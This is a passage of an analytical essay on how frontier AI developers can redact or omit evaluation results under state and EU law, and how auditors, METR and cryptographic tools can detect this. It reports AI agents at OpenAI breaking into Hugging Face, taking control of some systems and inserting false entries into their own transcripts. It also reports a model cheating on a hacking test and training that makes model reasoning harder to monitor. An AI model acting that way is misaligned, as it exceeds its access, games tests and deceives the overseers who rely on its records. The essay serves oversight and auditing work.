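SB 53 requires the developer to explain the redaction in the second version and to keep the redacted score for five years. The third version never included the score, so the developer has no redaction to explain, and the law does not clearly require it to keep the score. A developer that wants to avoid questions will probably choose this version. California's Office of Emergency Services, which administers much of the law, can read the public report but does not automatically get a fuller one.

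SB 53 limits how far the developer can soften the summary. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. "We found no sign of dangerous biological abilities" would be very hard to defend after a score of 62%. When a result is withheld, this ban may protect readers better than the redaction rule does, because it covers the overall impression a report gives.

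New York's rules are almost identical, so readers there would see the same report. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, because the legislature wanted claims about models to be easier to verify. An independent auditor could probably see the 62% score, since it has a right to all materials reasonably necessary to check whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework. But the audit is annual, so the auditor might not see the score until many months after the release. If the auditor's report mentions the score, the developer can redact it from the copies for the public and the state for any of the permitted reasons.

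A developer that has signed the European code has to give much more to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Its model report would include both scores, the experts' average, the scoring method and an account of how the team tried to bring out the model's full ability. It would also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the test.

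The AI Office should receive this by the day the model goes on sale. If it thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The interim report has to justify the release but can leave out the test results, so the model could be on sale for three weeks before any regulator sees the 62%. The developer then has to keep a detailed description of the test and its results until at least March 2038.

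The European public might learn only that the model has significant biological abilities and that the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. If the developer removed the score from the public summary, the code would not require it to mark the omission. But most companies publish one system card worldwide, so Europeans also see any redaction marks that California requires. Californian officials, however, have no similar way to see the full report in Brussels.

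### Full results, summaries and missing tests

The state laws go further than the STREAM reporting standard in one respect, because they require a large developer to summarize every catastrophic-risk assessment it carries out under its framework, not just those it chooses to report. A report that left one out entirely would be incomplete.

None of the laws defines a summary, so one sentence could cover 40 tests. The developer also writes the framework, so it largely decides which tests it must report. It does not have to report experimental tests outside the framework, the number of versions it tried, or the runs it excluded from a score. The retention rule covers only information that the developer removed from a published document, so it does not cover the evaluation log or the transcripts unless they contain that information.

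The European code covers far more of the underlying evidence. The model report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", although the developer initially decides which results are relevant.

The random samples help check exclusions because a developer cannot pick its most flattering transcripts. In the invented hacking test described earlier, the model cheated in 15 of 100 attempts. A random sample of five transcripts would have a 56% chance of including at least one case of cheating, and a sample of 20 would have a 97% chance. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and probably should when a score depends heavily on how the developer treated cheating.

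The state redaction rules apply when a developer publishes a document to comply with the law, so they mostly do not cover reports by outside evaluators. The duty to describe and justify each redaction therefore did not apply to METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

The European Commission's code asks developers to attach any available reports from independent evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements permit. A strict nondisclosure agreement could therefore keep an evaluator's own account from the AI Office, even if the developer's report includes the scores. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code also requires developers to have qualified external evaluators test their models. The code allows exceptions, which developers must justify in their model reports.

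### Models that stay inside the company

The state laws require a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, meaning that it makes the model available for others to use. If the developer in the example had been too alarmed to ever release the model, it would not have had to publish anything about the score. Lending a model to an outside evaluator does not count as deployment, which is sensible because otherwise every outside test would have to wait for a public report. A limited release to a few paying customers seems to count.

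If the developer still uses the unreleased model for its own research, the states require it to send a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk *from internal use*. The biology score would belong in that summary if the developer had considered, for example, whether an employee could use the model to make a weapon, but might not if the test was only about what customers could do. The summary is due every three months unless another reasonable schedule is set, which the developer can do itself in California but only with the state's agreement in New York and Illinois.

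The code's signatories promise to keep assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the model report is due when the model goes on the market, so the AI Office would not routinely receive the results for a model that never reaches the market. It would learn a little about future models from the reports on current ones, which must outline the developer's plans for the next six months.

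These limits matter more as developers do more of their research with unreleased models. California officials would learn about test results on such models only through a confidential summary that the developer writes.

### Who checks the reason for a redaction

Nobody in California or New York routinely checks developers' redactions. Unless somebody challenges its redactions, a developer does not have to show that they are necessary, and the laws do not expressly let a regulator demand the hidden text. The attorney general could probably obtain it through ordinary investigative powers or in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to be suspicious. A description of the redaction such as "trade secret, one paragraph" gives little reason for suspicion, and the developer can shorten the description if a fuller one would reveal the secret.

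California and New York both considered audit requirements that their final laws omit. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of independent audits, which would have started in 2030, among the changes to SB 53 that addressed opponents' concerns. New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, required annual audits and the retention of unredacted material for government review, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version has no audit requirement.

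Illinois's law requires audits, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first in the United States to do so. The auditor checks compliance with the section that contains the redaction rule and has a right to see unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. Someone outside the company should therefore check whether each redaction was necessary and properly described.

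The developer chooses and pays this auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer may also prevent the auditor from taking away notes or copies, which makes the auditor's work harder to review later.

Illinois gives a private auditor more access than it gives its own officials. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive a redacted audit report, and if they ask the developer for access, the law again entitles them to the redacted version. Another provision exempts "any unredacted version" in their possession from public-records requests. Legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one, but the act does not explain how.

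The developer can redact the audit report for the same reasons it can redact its other documents. It could lawfully remove a trade secret that the auditor quotes, but it would struggle to justify removing the auditor's conclusion that a redaction was unnecessary. Readers in Illinois may therefore learn that a developer redacted too much, even if they never see the redacted text.

In the EU, the AI Office can compare the full report with the public summary to see what the developer removed. The code does not require it to do this or to tell the public what it finds, and it may lack the staff. When the code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter praised the office's technical staff but warned that there were too few of them, and called for its safety unit to grow to 100 people. Their statement appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security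 Chapter*.

None of the four regimes requires anyone to tell the public whether a redaction was material to a conclusion. Charnock and colleagues recommend this disclosure for embedded assessments. Two of them, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, were vice-chairs of the groups that drafted the European code.

### Public-records exemptions

Journalists and campaigners often get documents about a company by asking the agency that regulates it. The three states' laws largely prevent this. California exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and protected whistleblower reports from employees from its Public Records Act. New York exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries. Illinois exempts all of these, as well as unredacted audit reports and the auditor's working papers.

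New York's exemption seems to contain a drafting slip. It covers summaries that developers submit under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably read it as the legislature intended.

These exemptions cover whole categories of documents. Unlike a federal agency that has to produce a Vaughn index, a California agency can withhold an internal-use summary without reviewing it line by line, even if most of it is harmless.

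The California legislature justified the exemptions by saying that the documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Developers would also have a strong reason to send vague summaries if competitors could request them. The case for confidentiality is reasonable, but it depends on officials doing something useful with what they receive. New York lets its office pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies. California expressly allows such sharing only for incident reports and employees' reports, and Illinois only for incident reports.

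All three states will publish annual reports with anonymized totals of the incidents they have reviewed. California's begin in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The reports don't have to include the number of redactions or withheld test results. The states could not count most withheld results anyway, because developers don't have to report them.

California's exemption does not mention transparency reports, so it would also need to change if the state began to collect unredacted versions. General trade-secret protections might cover many of the passages that would otherwise be redacted, but a developer would reasonably want firmer protection before handing over the details of a biological-weapons test.

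Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information such as trade secrets. EU citizens and residents can request the Commission's documents under a 2001 regulation, but the Commission may refuse to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The state exemptions contain no comparable public interest test.

### Enforcement and amendments up to December 2026

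The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026, after developers had had a year to work out with the AI Office how to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, obtain access to models and order recalls.

California's SB 53 is almost a year old, but no penalty under it appears to have become public. Early in 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had published contact details for reports but not yet its official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said in February that it was too soon to judge it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener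 also thought audit requirements might return under the next governor. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires independent child safety audits of another kind of AI company, companion chatbot operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

Congress could still pass a law that replaces the state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that discouraged state regulation of AI, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In Illinois, a developer may follow a designated federal standard instead of SB 315 only if that standard requires substantially equivalent independent audits.

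Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its audit requirement starts in January 2028, so the first redacted audit reports are unlikely to appear before then.

New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. By November the state had opened registration for large developers, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act*. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, including additional reporting and publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could use this power to require a count of all planned, invalid and withheld evaluations, or to ask for unredacted reports in confidence. Developers might challenge such rules in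 court, but New York could try to impose them without passing another law.

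## Checking redactions and looking for missing results

An auditor can check a redaction by reading what the developer removed and judging whether the stated reason justifies removing it. A missing result leaves no redacted passage to examine, so finding one takes different methods and usually more access. Passing one check is weak evidence of passing the other, since a developer could have a good reason for every redaction in its report and still omit alarming test results.

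### METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions

METR has publicly judged the redactions in two of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk. Its October 2025 review covered the report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its March 2026 review covered the one on Claude Opus 4.6. Both times METR read the full text and applied the same four criteria:

| Criterion | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what did Anthropic remove? | Fairly small technical details about training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research, all marked in place | Five passages, each with a footnote |
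| Justification: are the stated reasons right? | Yes. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. | Mostly. One passage labeled intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and the "public safety" label should have added "operational security". |
| Balance: is the tradeoff between Anthropic's interests and transparency reasonable? | Yes. Publishing the details would have had little benefit or done harm. | Yes, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage at little cost |
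| Materiality: did the redactions matter to METR's assessment? | Two did | They had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

The two material redactions in October concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to remove the details but recommended that it summarize them. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in training effort, along with some details about Opus 4.1. METR relied partly on the redacted information when it agreed that the risk from Opus 4.1 was low, so readers have to take that conclusion on trust even though the redaction was justified.

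Under METR's wording, a redaction is material only if it bears on METR's disagreements with the report. A hidden passage that persuaded METR to agree would not count, though readers would want to know about it just as much. In practice, METR also commented on how the redactions affected its conclusions in general, which is the more useful test.

METR disclosed that Anthropic could also redact sensitive information from the March review itself and, because the process was still a pilot, could veto its publication. METR also disclosed that it had rephrased one minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. An appendix lists the objections METR dropped after Anthropic revised its own report, so readers can see what the private exchange changed.

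METR's May 2026 review covered the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. There were no redactions to assess, so a review of redactions alone would have found nothing wrong. Some evidence was unpublished, but METR did not examine its omission.

Yet METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR also found that Anthropic's summary of an employee survey had counted one missing answer as a "no".

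METR had found a similar problem in March. Anthropic's sabotage report said that none of 16 employees surveyed believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the model's system card, three had originally called this likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. The sabotage report gave only the final answers and contained no redaction there, so METR noticed the omission only because it compared the report with another document.

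### Tracing from computing jobs to the log

To check that an evaluation log is complete, an auditor has to start from a record that somebody else keeps for another purpose and look for each test in the log. Comparing each log entry with its transcripts will show whether the entries are accurate, but it will not reveal tests that have no entry. Accountants look for unrecorded sales in the same way, starting from the delivery slips and looking for each one in the accounts.

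For AI evaluations, the best starting point is usually the list of computing jobs. Developers' scheduling software records who started each job, when, and how many chips it used, because teams compete for the chips and somebody has to pay for them. It is much harder to run an awkward test without creating a job than to leave it out of the log.

The auditor could work like this:

1. Get the job list for a fixed period directly from the staff who run the computers, not from the team that ran the tests.
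2. Pick out the jobs that loaded the model and ran test code.
3. Look for each of these jobs in the evaluation log.
4. Ask for an explanation, and the transcripts, whenever a job has no entry.

Many unmatched jobs will have innocent explanations. One evaluation may need hundreds of jobs, and some will have crashed. Others will be debugging runs, though an auditor should read a few of those, since someone could label a test "debugging" to hide its result.

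Suppose that 200 jobs should be in the log and 10 are missing. The auditor has time to check a random sample of 51, which leaves 149 unchecked. The sample fails to expose the problem only if all 10 missing jobs are among the 149. The chance of this is

(149/200) × (148/199) × … × (140/191) ≈ 0.049,

so the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing job. The odds are much worse if fewer jobs are missing:

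| Jobs missing, out of 200 | Chance that a sample of 51 finds at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 190 |
| 2 | 45% | 155 |
| 5 | 77% | 90 |
| 10 | 95% | 51 |

Random sampling is therefore good at catching sloppy record-keeping, but it will probably miss a single terrible result that a developer has hidden. If the log gives the job numbers for each test, a short program can compare all 200 jobs with the log. The auditor can then use the sample for checks that need human judgment, such as reading transcripts to see whether each job matches its log entry. It also makes sense to check every job from the last few weeks before a release and every job on the most dangerous subjects.

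Some tests don't use the developer's own computers. The auditor may find these through contractors' invoices, bills for other companies' servers, or contracts with outside evaluators.

The developer also controls the job list and could delete entries. But several departments rely on that list, and its total chip time should roughly match what the developer paid for. Someone trying to hide a test would have to alter several records that different people keep.

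### The missing transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research used this method when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, working mainly from transcripts of individual agents' actions. They could check the transcripts against a separate source, OpenAI's copy of a shared storage area where the agents had left one another messages. If the researchers found a message but not the transcript of the agent that wrote it, they knew a transcript was missing.

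On the first visit, at the end of July 2026, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the researchers asked for them. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The full set of messages arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the transcripts were. They proposed a broader set on August 3, but OpenAI said assembling it would take substantial additional time. METR had already told OpenAI it was willing to continue with the existing transcripts if the report clearly described the limitation.

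On the second visit, in early August, the researchers took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for each message's author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers found authors for only three of them. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found authors for six. It then repeated the exercise with a sample of 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and found authors for 25% of those. Allowing for authors that the search had missed, the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

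OpenAI shared this result and invited the researchers back. On the third visit, in mid-August, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing their total to about 1,300. The researchers tried to trace another 100 messages. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them, identified the probable or certain author of six more, and could not trace the last one.

METR concluded that the agents in the new set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. That is a reasonable best estimate, but one failure in a sample of 100 could easily occur even if the set lacked the agents that wrote 4% of the messages. Many of the transcripts also had gaps, for example because an agent's software environment had restarted and wiped recent history. METR therefore estimated that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity. OpenAI redacted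 part of METR's method for estimating the losses from restarts, so readers cannot fully check that estimate.

The extra transcripts changed the report considerably. The researchers learned only on the third visit that the agents had inserted false entries into about 7% of the transcripts. They could also work out the order of events and correct some misunderstandings. If they had published after the second visit, their report would have been honest about its gaps but much less informative.

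How OpenAI selected the transcripts mattered as much as how many there were. Searching for known signs of an intrusion tends to find what the searcher already knows about. For the third visit, OpenAI took every transcript from the relevant tests and dates that mentioned the agents' message board. An auditor should ask for a simple rule like this, because it leaves the developer little room to choose and somebody else can repeat the search.

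The investigation had weaknesses that tracing could not fix. OpenAI copied the messages after agents had gained control of some of its systems, so the agents could have altered the messages, though METR thought this unlikely. AI agents did most of the tracing for the researchers and made mistakes. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a new storage system and erased the earlier messages, so the researchers saw only one transcript from before that date. They had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps from the period after it.

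### Interviews and written assertions

When the records are gone or off limits, an auditor can interview people. The researchers spoke with nine OpenAI employees in some depth, partly to find out how OpenAI had put the transcripts together. An auditor looking for missing tests should talk to the engineers who ran them as well as the managers who wrote the report, preferably one at a time. The auditor is likely to learn more by asking "Which tests did you stop early?" than by asking "Is the report complete?"

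For its October 2025 review, METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or on the documents it relied on. This is useful to ask because a few interviews would probably miss the one person who knows about a problem.

An auditor can also ask the developer for written answers. METR did this in its evaluation of GPT-5 with an "assurance checklist", and later used a similar one with Anthropic. The checklist covers assumptions that METR's conclusions depend on but that METR cannot easily confirm itself. After Anthropic completed it, METR asked for more detail on some of the answers and on other material it had received. For example, it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors. It also asked how far training might have influenced the model's written reasoning, since a model that has learned to write acceptable-looking reasoning is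 harder to monitor.

As with GPT-5, the public has seen only part of this exchange. METR published its questions to Anthropic but could not publish the answers. This weakens the checklists, because a former employee who could recognize a false answer cannot point it out without seeing it.

A written assertion has other limits. The person who signs it may not know what another team did. A carefully worded answer can also be true but misleading. For example, "No evaluation under our safety framework crossed the threshold" does not cover experiments run outside the framework. The developer may also lie. Financial auditors collect signed statements from a company's managers every year, but under their professional standards these statements are not enough evidence on their own.

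The main value of an assertion is that it removes excuses. If a missing test turns up later, a company that has signed a clear statement can't easily say that it misunderstood what the auditor wanted. A useful one might read:

> "Between March 1 and June 30 we ran 40 evaluations of this model and its earlier versions. The attached list contains all of them, including those we abandoned, those we consider invalid and those contractors ran for us. We asked the head of every team with access to the model, and we know of no other evaluations."

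The mention of earlier versions closes a common loophole. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting evaluations, includes a similar question about whether anyone ran the evaluation on previous versions of the model without reporting it.

### Fixing a result with a hash

Cryptography can replace some of this trust in people. The simplest tool is a commitment, a code that the developer publishes now so that it cannot change a secret result later. In the invented hacking test, the model passed 45 of 100 attempts under the registered rule. To commit to that result without revealing it, the developer would:

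1. Write down the result, for example "Evaluation 17, release candidate 3, 45 passes out of 100".
2. Generate a long random number, called a salt.
3. Put the result and the salt together through a hash function such as SHA-256 to get a code of 64 characters.
4. Publish the code with the date, and keep the result and the salt secret.
5. Give the result and the salt to an auditor later. The auditor runs the same function and checks that the code matches.

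Without the salt, anyone could use a computer to hash all 101 possible scores in an instant and see which one matched. With a long enough salt, there are far too many combinations to try.

Nobody knows a practical way to find a different result and salt that produce the same code, so the developer can't later change 45 passes to 35. But the commitment does not show that 45 was the true score, because the developer could have committed to a false number. It could also run the test twice, commit to both results and reveal only the better one. If the commitments are numbered, readers can see that the developer never revealed one of them, but a test it never committed to leaves no gap in the numbers.

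Publishing the hash of a test plan before the test starts is better than publishing only the hash of a result, because the developer then has to reveal what happened or explain why it hasn't. *Evaluation Cards* suggests that evaluators report such hashes when they cannot publish a preregistration.

### Committing to many results at once

A developer with hundreds of results can commit to all of them with a single code by using a Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs. With four results, it looks like this:

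```
                 Root = hash(E, F)
                /                 \
       E = hash(A, B)         F = hash(C, D)
        /        \             /        \
       A          B           C          D
    result 1   result 2    result 3   result 4
```

A, B, C and D are the salted hashes of the four results. The developer hashes A and B together to get E, and C and D together to get F. It then hashes E and F together to get the root, and publishes only the root.

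Suppose an auditor wants to check result 3. The developer gives the auditor the result, its salt, and the codes D and E. The auditor calculates C from the result and the salt, F from C and D, and the root from E and F. If the calculated root matches the published one, result 3 was in the tree when the developer published the root and has not changed since. The auditor learns nothing about the other three results.

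The method works well for large logs because the number of extra codes grows slowly. Checking one result takes two extra codes in a log of four results and 10 in a log of 1,024.

If the developer had run a fifth test and left it out, the remaining four results would still produce a valid root. The auditor's calculation for result 3 would be correct but would not reveal the fifth test. The auditor would have to learn about that test from another source, such as the job list, and then ask the developer to show where it was in the tree.

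### Running the test in secure hardware

Secure hardware can show that the model produced the score, which a hash can't do, but only if people trust the hardware's manufacturer. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area called an enclave, which the computer's owner cannot inspect or interfere with. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the exact program that ran there.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to let a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other run a test together. The developer loads its encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor loads its encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and produces a signed statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, code and questions. The statement goes into a public log. The auditor never sees the model, and the developer can't train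 on the questions because it never sees them. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and ran three standard tests on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 prompts per test. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, and the graphics chip was about 110 times as fast. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of graphics chips seems to leave out the cost of the enclave itself. Schnabl and colleagues expect that newer graphics chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

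The prototype also had to use a compressed version of the model. This version answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version running on the graphics chip. A signed result for a compressed model may therefore understate what the full model can do, which would be a serious flaw in a test of dangerous abilities.

The signed statement covers only tests run in the enclave. A developer could first test the model privately with questions similar to the auditor's, and bring it to the enclave only once it expected a good score. The design also doesn't protect against someone cutting the enclave's connection, which could keep a result out of the public log.

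Everyone also has to trust the hardware vendor. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties could run the same test on several vendors' hardware, so readers can choose which vendor to trust. But a flaw in any of those products could then leak the model or the questions.

### Proving the computation mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof does a similar job without special hardware. It lets people verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret information behind it. Here, they can verify that a particular secret model gave a particular answer to a particular question.

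*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to whole evaluations. The developer converts its model into a fixed series of arithmetic steps and publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer chooses a set of test questions, runs the model on them, and generates a proof for each answer that a model whose weights have that hash produced it. It publishes the proofs together or combines them into a single proof of the overall score. A user who doubts that the developer is still running the same model can challenge it to produce a proof for a new answer.

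The models were tiny by today's standards and included a handwritten-digit recognizer and a GPT-2-style language model. Proofs for language models took especially large amounts of computation because each token needed its own proof.

Letting a developer prove only the overall score protects its secrets, but can also hide serious flaws. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system with a good average score that works much better on white and male faces. A proof of the average would be valid, but nobody outside could see the disparity.

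Proofs for larger models were impractical until recently. *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days, plus about 23 days to prepare the commitments. In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, which can handle Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one graphics chip. At that speed, 2,000 tokens would take under 20 seconds, although FlashProve can handle only 1,024 at a time. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

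Generating the proofs still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve proves the output of a slightly different version of the model, which uses whole-number arithmetic and has no randomness in its answers. One use Anthropic suggests is letting outside evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

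*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a second system from the same month, which can prove a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model in about a minute and a half, for 6.4 cents. Proving a test with 1,000 such answers would cost about $64. But tests of AI agents can use millions of tokens per attempt, and the longest text Solberg tried had 16,384. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, so they would gradually leak a model's secret weights. They suit models whose weights are already public.

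Solberg also found that if someone cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts what is left as a valid shorter reply. A developer could therefore hide dangerous instructions by ending the transcript just before the model gives them. Sable prevents this by also proving that the model stopped where the transcript ends.

Another approach needs less computation but gives less certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer puts all the intermediate steps of the model's calculation into a Merkle tree and reveals only selected paths through it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an earlier system needed 388 seconds to prove it in full. The proofs were larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes. Spot checks like these might make more sense for long tests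 of agents, where proving every step would take too much computation.

### Connecting the proofs to the jobs

The developer decides which results to submit to any of these tools. If it runs 40 evaluations and submits 37, it can get 37 valid proofs. Faster proofs won't reveal the three missing results, because those results were never part of the calculation.

The developer could make hiding a test much harder by connecting the commitments to its scheduling software. The software would require a registration number before starting a test, and a third party would already hold the hash of the matching test plan. After the release, the third party would compare the registrations with the results it had received. The developer would have to explain any registration without a result.

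In principle, the developer could also commit to its complete job list and give a zero-knowledge proof that every test on the list has an entry in the evaluation log. Outsiders could check this without seeing either record. None of the systems described above does this, but comparing two lists is far simpler than proving what a large language model calculated.

The proof would be reliable only if the job list were complete, though. An engineer could still run a test on a machine that the scheduling software does not control, or on chips rented under another account. To find this hardware, an auditor would have to compare the purchase records with the machines on site.

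## How outsiders can learn what was left out

Journalists, researchers and legislators can't search a developer's job list or count the machines in its data centers. They have to rely on what the developer has published, unless someone who has seen more speaks up or the law forces the developer to answer.

### Comparing successive reports

Anyone can compare a new report with the previous one and start by asking about changed ratings or missing paragraphs. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, raised the company's rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had discovered that from May 2025 to April 2026 its filters against biological-weapons requests had not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to its models. The Next Web reported that around 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and that the setting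 that switched off the filters also switched off the logging. The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

Comparing a developer's reports mostly reveals what the developer has decided to correct, but the corrections can be important. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes new figures on how often Anthropic accidentally let a model's written reasoning influence its rewards in training, which makes that reasoning harder to trust. This happened in 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had previously believed it had removed almost all such cases. Readers of the February report could hardly have discovered this themselves. Anyone who accepted an earlier argument that relied on reading these models' reasoning now has a reason to reconsider it.

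Small edits are harder to notice, so developers should list them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists its edits on the second page. The day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation that came from a different model and updated its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of that group's report.

Unless a document lists its changes and the reasons for them, readers may see that the text has changed but not why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies' safety commitments seemed to have weakened over time, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

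Reviewers can help by tracking versions themselves. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. When METR (2026) reviewed part of the February risk report, it promised another review if changes in Anthropic's next public version materially affected METR's opinions.

A contents page can show that something was left out. The one in Anthropic's February risk report lists appendix 7.7 only as "[Appendix redacted]". It comes between an appendix on security protection levels and one on the security of model weights, so it may also deal with security, though this is a guess. If Anthropic dropped the line from a later edition and renumbered the rest, only outsiders who had kept the old file would know that the appendix had existed. Comparing versions can't reveal a result that a developer left out of all of them.

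### Reviewers who see more than the public

METR published two reports on Anthropic on November 5, 2026. One was the assessment of research speed. The other, listed on METR's *Updates* page, was a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR also saw the private version and concluded that the public one understated Anthropic's acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that point, and that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

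Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public statement was literally true. But it would also have been true at 1.2, and readers couldn't tell which it was. At 1.97, a tiny error in the estimate could have meant that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, whereas 1.2 would have been far below it. Publishing the number to one decimal place would have shown how close it was, and it is hard to see what a competitor would have gained from that.

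In the statement ETV Bharat carried, Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but did not respond to the criticism of the August report. On November 10 Anthropic announced, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall pace and what it expected from its next models. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic did not say what it would do as a result, only that it was evaluating the implications.

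The public did not learn how close Anthropic had been to its threshold until 83 days after the August report came out, and learned it then only because Anthropic had given METR access. A developer that expected such a finding could decline the review or share less.

Deeper access doesn't always reveal a serious problem. METR also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that models act against their developer's intentions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

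The August report also included a review by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model's 24-minute review described the section as candid and largely faithful. But it also mentioned an incident that Anthropic had redacted in full, described it as among the most informative about the models' alignment, and argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account.

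Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. thezvi worried that the hidden incident might be worse than the failures in the report, which Anthropic described as only a "representative sample".

A review by a developer's own model is not independent, and the developer could drop a review it disliked. But such a review takes almost no money or effort, so a developer could reasonably promise in advance to publish it, with any redactions marked.

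### Taking a finding to the board or the government

An evaluator that can't publish a finding may still be able to report it to someone who can act on it. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator go first to a senior employee, then to the board and, in grave cases, to a government body. Evaluators would usually do this when the developer's staff know about a serious weakness and have not fixed it.

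Each step of escalation brings in people less involved in the original decision, but none of them has to tell the public. A board could order a fix and keep the matter confidential. That may be good for safety, but outsiders would know no more than before.

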